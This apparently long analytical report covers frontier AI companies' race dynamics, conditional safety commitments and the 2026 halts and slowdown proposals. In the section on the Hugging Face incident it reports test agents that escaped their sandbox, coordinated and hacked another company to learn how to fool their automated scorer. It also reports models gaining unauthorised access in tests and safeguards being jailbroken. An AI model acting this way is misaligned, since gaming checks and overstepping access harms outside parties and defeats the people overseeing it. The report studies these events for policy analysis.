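- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune (2025). The last condition, that a company's safeguards must remain better than its rival's, limits the damage. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two companies with this clause both score 10. If one slips to 8, the other may drop to 9 but no further, and the first cannot then use the clause to go lower. Two companies that apply the rule honestly therefore cannot keep lowering each other's safeguards. But if a third company without such a rule releases a dangerous model at 2, both may drop to 3. The least careful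 developer then sets the standard for everyone, much as in Polborn's model of a race. In practice there is no such score, and each company would judge for itself whether its safeguards were still better than the rival's.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it needed stronger safeguards. The new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI accepted this overhead while Anthropic and Google were close behind or level, which is evidence against the simplest story of a race to the bottom. By then it was also rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

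### Would Anthropic stop if others did not?

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

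These promises were never as firm as they sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had always made some allowance for reckless behaviour by others. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. If OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, this exception spread between companies in the same way as the safety policies themselves.

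| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | It pauses | It might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It does not train or deploy the model | It might lower its required safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It aims to carry out its own plans, but does not promise to meet the stricter industry-wide standards | It may continue |
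| 3.1, April 2026 | The same | It may continue, but would consider pausing |

The largest change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in version 3.0 (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The policy says of these recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its stricter promise in anticipation of what its rivals might do.

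The new version requires a delay in two cases, both involving a *highly capable* model, one that passes the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match them or delay.

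Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival. In Armstrong's model, a leader takes more risk as the runner-up gets closer, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to do the same. A revision in April added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

If Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on the danger that rivals' models already pose, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause does not require this approval, but it does require OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

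In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he respects the company for saying so. He considers it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly later or change the policy just before a release.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Claude Opus 4 was its first model released under that standard. Anthropic said that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but the timing suggests that a company in a hurry can lower a requirement without mentioning its rivals.

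### One dangerous model under five policies

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a test that depends on what is already available. xAI's August 2025 policy instead set fixed numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information.

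Suppose a company has trained a model that could replace the few specialists needed to design a new biological weapon. The company's filters block dangerous requests, but it needs six more months to build security that would stop well-funded attackers from stealing the model. Last week a rival released an equally capable model without either protection.

| Policy | What it lets the company do |
| --- | --- |
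| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release now if it meets the four conditions, including staying more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release now with its existing filters and security, since the stronger security is only a recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release now if it decides not to adopt the stronger security because others have not |
| Meta, February 2025 | Put the model in a lower risk category if the rival's release means that it no longer uniquely enables an attack |
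| xAI, August 2025 | Rely on its filters only if they meet the numerical limit, whatever the rival has done |

The rival's release makes the least difference at Anthropic and xAI. xAI's limit applies whatever competitors do, but it is weak for a model this dangerous, since someone who can ask hundreds of questions may need only a few answers. Anthropic no longer promises the stronger security, whether or not a rival has released anything, but it plans to keep the filters regardless of what others do.

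Under any of these policies, the company could still wait six months to release the model, but an employee who wanted to wait would have a harder time persuading managers. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the employee could have argued that releasing the model would break a rule unless the company formally changed it, while under the 2026 policy the employee can only argue that waiting would be wise.

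### Conditional promises

The argument for making such promises conditional is that one company halting alone may not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already explains to anyone how to make a weapon, a second unfiltered model gives an attacker little new information. The company that halts also loses customers, which reduces its influence over safety.

This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker needs only one unfiltered model, so the risks from two such models largely overlap. But each new model adds another chance that a model will escape human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the total risk is almost 2%, and a company that stops removes about half of it. Even for misuse, a second release makes the harm harder to undo, because both companies would have to withdraw their models.

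One objection to conditional promises is that each company can wait for the other. If two developers each promise to adopt strong security once they have evidence that the other has, both can go without it indefinitely and still keep their word. This is the bad equilibrium from the mathematical models. As with the 2023 pause, the promises would work better if they took effect once both companies had signed, set a date for both to comply, and let an outsider check that they had.

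A conditional promise is better than none, because rivals can see what they would get in return for being careful. They have little reason to slow down in response to an unconditional promise that everyone expects a company to abandon under pressure. The main weakness of Anthropic's present terms is that they require so much evidence about *all* its relevant competitors that one secretive or careless company can release Anthropic from its obligation.

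### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

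If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading developer would no longer face the runner-up that, in Armstrong's model, makes it careless about safety. OpenAI would also lose much of its business, which is one reason to doubt that it would ever agree that the conditions had been met.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate because of its stated focus on safety and its place at the frontier. But OpenAI could deny that Anthropic is safe enough. It could cite a November 2026 statement in which a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI could also say that it expects to reach AGI first, which is hard to refute when the two companies are so close. The promise would do the most good in a close race, when it is also hardest to tell who is ahead.

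The two companies also withhold the evidence that would settle the question. In November 2026, the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI would need that kind of evidence to know whether it should stop competing.

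OpenAI's leaders could still make the Charter work by naming an independent panel to decide when a rival qualifies for help and agreeing in advance what that help would be. Without such steps, the promise to help a rival depends on OpenAI's willingness to declare that it has lost.

### Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold

The same redactions made it hard for outsiders to judge Anthropic's most important announcement under its own policy. The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if better algorithms and more compute normally made training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective, which is two years' progress in one.

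In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR found that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The measurement is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), however, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that as of November Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

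On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its forecasts for later models and the general speed of its progress, not on the performance of its existing models. Outsiders cannot check these forecasts, which concern unnamed future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the prospectus also considers where the research is heading.

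Anthropic may have found the announcement easier to make because the policy no longer required a pause in response. A company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it has not quite reached that threshold. Investors might also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up.

Under the policy, Anthropic responds to the threshold mostly with more monitoring and research. It plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans ambitious security projects and better tests of its safeguards. It would have to delay its models only if it were clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they had all made strong safety arguments that it could not match. With OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic could reasonably say it lacks clear evidence of a lead, which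 the first condition requires.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. He described the delay as proactive. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it could end both the delay and the waiting period without changing the policy.

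## Halts by a single company in 2026

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that a developer that stops alone loses its position without making anyone safer. Three interruptions in the next six months partly tested this claim. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public in April, the US government made the company withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI stopped some of its training in July after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Rivals could continue their work, except that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

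| | Claude Mythos Preview | The June order | OpenAI's pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | OpenAI |
| What stopped | General release of one model | All access to two Anthropic models | Some training, and the release of one model |
| What continued | Access for selected partners, and sales of other models | Sales of other models | Smaller training runs and work on products |
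| How long | 63 days, until a public version | 19 days | Two weeks for some training, at most about 40 days for the largest run |

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that people had missed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Such a model helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair flaws or to exploit them. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It published a 244-page model card but announced no plans for a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

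The defenders' head start was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later, on April 23. Britain's AISI then found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though nobody was actively defending that network. OpenAI's safeguards made GPT-5.5 harder to misuse, but AISI's experts had needed only six hours to get around them.

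AISI thought these hacking abilities were coming from general improvements in programming and in working alone, without developers training for them. If so, any developer that makes a better coding model will eventually make one that is better at hacking, and one company's restraint can only delay the danger until another company builds a similar model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its plans because of Mythos. It could not have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days. It may have released the model earlier than planned, but there is no evidence that it did.

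There is also little sign that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by early June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. It would presumably have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone if it had enough chips to run it, but it probably did not. A shortage of compute later led Anthropic to plan to remove even the public version of Mythos from subscriptions, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*. If Anthropic could not have served all its customers, it gave up less by holding the model back, as with the first Claude in 2022.

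Anthropic used the time to build safeguards. In the month before the public launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. With help from the US government, AISI and private testers, it spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that blocked risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. The same day, it released the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to its partners.

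Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after it had considered no safeguards sufficient. The company was also preparing to list its shares, so it had a reason to hurry. But by the end of June no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, which suggests that the work on safeguards had some effect.

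### The government withdraws two models

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after Fable went on sale. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's letter gave no details that would contradict its account. If Anthropic is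 right, the order did little for security, since anyone could have done the same with a model that remained on sale.

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not do so, but two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, therefore had little chance to benefit from the suspension.

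Developers of open-weight models were better placed to benefit. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that businesses were turning to coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z AI) as a second source. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) expected Chinese developers to benefit. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, said in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the restrictions encouraged companies around the world to choose cheap Chinese models.

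Forrester's *Total Recall* concluded that few businesses had built Fable into their products in three days, so the withdrawal probably caused little disruption. It advised businesses not to depend on a single frontier model, but also advised against switching to a foreign one, because foreign models carry their own export-control risks. The US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026), but it had been doing so since an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude.

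The order affected Anthropic's lead more than its customer numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost as capable as Fable, reached the public on July 9, 30 days after Fable's launch. Fable was available for only about 11 of those days. Without government intervention, and if OpenAI had released Sol to everyone on June 26, Fable would have had 17 days without a close rival. The order therefore shortened Anthropic's lead by perhaps only a week, because the government also held back OpenAI.

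When Fable returned on July 1, Anthropic planned to include it in most subscriptions for one week and then charge for it separately. By July 18 it had decided to keep Fable in its more expensive plans. Willison thought competition from Sol had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

The order could also have damaged the share sale. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%, because Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its main product. But by November, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and its revenue had grown by about 47% in the quarter after the order.

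During the 19 days, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Mythos 5 returned on June 26 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them, and a large amount of compute for the tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same.

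### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some escaped these restrictions, began to cooperate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

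METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them.

OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. It could have stopped the tests earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen agents communicating and getting onto the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant that behavior was. They made repairs and the tests resumed. OpenAI blames poor escalation of the warnings and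 does not mention pressure from rivals.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Press accounts of the pause differ. The Stack's headline, *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, suggests that all such training stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) is more precise, reporting that OpenAI paused some aspects of training while continuing smaller runs, other research and product work.

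Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI, but their investigation did not cover the company's remedies. Information about the pause therefore comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's September announcement about Astra. These describe several interruptions of different lengths.

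| What OpenAI held back | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Resumed case by case, with many Astra workloads still stopped on August 18 |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Not stated | After two weeks |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Not stated | August 28 |
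| Some small experimental training runs | Not stated | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Delay announced August 7 | September 3 |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI did not say it had stopped training base models, which is an earlier stage.

Sam Altman had said by July 30 that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. If he meant the two-week pause, it began between July 19 and July 30 and ended between August 2 and August 13. The incident cannot have kept the largest run on hold for more than about 40 days. OpenAI called that run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the incident.

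OpenAI delayed Astra, which took no part in the attack, for a separate reason. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its safety policy. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after the largest run restarted and 44 days after the company disclosed the incident. It went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying customers, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*. OpenAI did not have to wait for the restarted run's results, because that run was for later versions. Astra might have come sooner without the pause, but OpenAI kept to its usual schedule. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company's main models over the previous year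 had been about 65 days apart.

### What OpenAI gained and lost

OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its sales still grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, and Astra tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index. The effects might appear later, in the models that the largest run was meant to improve.

The pause may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several people responsible for safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI kept researchers whom rivals would otherwise have hired, which offset some of the disadvantage of stopping.

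OpenAI used the time to separate its test environments from the internet and from one another, and to move staff to safety work. It also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

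Much of this did not need new research. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A halt of a few weeks can therefore be useful if a company spends it applying tools it already has.

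It is harder to tell whether the pause made Astra itself safer. OpenAI reported that in tests modelled on the incident, with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But it also credited Astra's better behaviour to long-running research. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to Astra's system card that finding no failures in these tests did not make the model reliable in other settings.

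OpenAI had met the conditions it set for resuming, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected that it would have to slow down again. Nine days after the largest run restarted, he wrote that no laboratory had good enough alignment and monitoring to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios.

### Did the whole frontier pause in August?

On August 19 Siegler wrote that the race seemed to be "sort of paused" at the frontier, and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI had slowed down, and the government was planning to vet new models before release.

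But the timing of earlier launches makes a quiet August unsurprising. After the cluster of launches in July, a developer that needs about two months to produce its next model would have nothing major to release until September, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did launch new models. Google also released a new Flash model in mid-August.

Siegler also suggested that the companies might have run out of compute, or that they were frightened by what their unreleased models could do. Altman gave some support to the second idea when he told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". But a lack of launches is weak evidence of what a company is training, and OpenAI is the only company for which there is good evidence of an interruption in training that month.

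Anthropic said on August 14 that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It had found that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. These cases were less serious than OpenAI's. Axios concluded that both companies were taking precautions but that neither was stopping.

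The events of August are better described as one company's partial halt during a gap between launches than as a pause across the whole field. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which is hard to reconcile with a field-wide pause.

### Can a company afford to stop alone?

The events of 2026 suggest that a single AI company can partially halt its work for a few weeks despite competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic withheld one model for nine weeks and lost two others for most of another three weeks. Almost all of this time fell within a quarter in which it made an operating profit. OpenAI held back its largest training run when it was level with its main rival, and was in joint first place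 a week after restarting the run.

These halts were much milder than a real stop, because both companies kept selling their other models. The June order is also weak evidence of what a company would choose on its own, because Anthropic was obeying the law and the government restrained its main competitor too.

A long halt would do a company much more harm than a short one. By Anthropic's figures, the length of task that AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If a company's models did not improve at all for 40 days, its rivals' models would by then handle tasks about a quarter longer than its own. After six months the tasks would be nearly three times as long, and after a year eight times. The company could probably recover from a 40-day delay with one good release, but after a year its customers and researchers might have gone elsewhere. These figures are too low if leads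 compound because AI builds better AI.

A halt by one company did not lead its rivals to stop. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, and Anthropic declined to pause when OpenAI did. This fits the prisoner's dilemma better than models in which rivals respond to one firm's caution by slowing down. But those models require a credible commitment, and neither company had promised to hold back for a set period. OpenAI published the details of its two-week pause only after it ended.

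The practice of giving a dangerous model to selected defenders first did spread. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the government may have pushed both companies in the same direction. A developer loses little revenue by taking this precaution, because it can still sell the rest of the model to everyone.

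The incident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause did. In September Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic delayed training its next model at the end of November, three months after OpenAI had resumed its largest run.

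## The 2026 campaign for a coordinated slowdown

The Hugging Face incident strengthened a campaign that had already begun. Between June and September 2026, AI companies, their employees and several lawmakers published proposals for slowing AI development together. The heads of the leading developers had refused to sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but some of them wrote proposals in 2026.

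| Date | Who | What they proposed or agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 4 | Anthropic | A mechanism for pausing together worldwide |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | American support for building the means to slow down |
| September 3 | Five state lawmakers | An immediate agreement among developers about their pace |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators, then coordination among companies, then among governments |
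| September 29 | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |

### The employees' statement

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. It wanted the mechanism because it thought AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight, but it did not offer to pause on its own.

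The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made a similar argument. AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier development. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

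The workers wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

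The request was therefore easy to support, since a company loses nothing until somebody uses the tools. The number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but it does not show that they would accept a slower launch of their own next model.

akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

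| Company | Saved list | Trask's count | Share of employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – |

The percentages are rough. Google's, for example, seems to be the number of signatories from the whole company divided by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The total number of signatories reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison.

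Senior people signed at a higher rate than junior ones. The senior signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

### The lawmakers' letter

One signatory, chief scientist John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Five weeks later, five state legislators made a similar request. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

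The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify it. The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted it to continue until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities, but proposed no way to measure either. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to move faster than legislation, but did not regard the framework as a substitute for laws.

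OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the lawmakers published their letter. There is no public sign that the companies have since negotiated such a framework.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* nine days later. In it, Amodei gives two reasons for having changed his mind.

The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI itself is doing more of the work. Safety research could fall behind even if it continues at its present speed.

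The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets they hadn't been told to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The two reasons support each other, because a fault that does little harm in today's models could be very dangerous in models a year from now, and faster progress leaves less time to fix it. But the forecast of a botnet is Amodei's own judgement, and the incident supports his argument less directly than it seems to. OpenAI had monitoring software but had left it switched off for those tests, so one could conclude that developers need to be more careful rather than slower. Amodei would probably answer that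 companies forget such things when they hurry, although OpenAI did not blame haste.

### The three steps

Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well.

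The first step is to embed evaluators in each frontier developer. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require other developers to do the same. Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

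In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need help from governments, because competition law makes some of this coordination difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach a verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the second and third steps would directly slow developers down, and no company can take them alone. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a developer is keeping to a limit on the speed of development, but no such limit existed in September.

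### How other companies replied

Sam Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and he promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected later comments by Altman and other executives. Altman expected AI progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has significant costs.

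Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right." Over the summer, he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology and have a reason to keep one another honest. They would also have a reason to exaggerate faults that might delay a rival's launch, so someone neutral would have to judge their findings.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Earlier in the year, he had proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models for dangers to national security. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

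Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, writing that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. This argument is much weaker for catastrophes than for unreliable products. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, which said competitive pressure keeps a company from simply choosing its own pace.

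Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws because market forces were already at work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

These positions partly follow commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and favoured pacing, Meta was behind and opposed it, and Nvidia sells more chips when developers hurry. Musk was also behind, but he agreed with Amodei.

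### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29 Trump met the AI industry's leaders at the White House. Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed a short agreement with him, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," the name he prefers.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits to which the companies agreed:

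| Layer | Its task |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems |
| An internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| An independent outside auditor | Assess whether the controls are working |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them |

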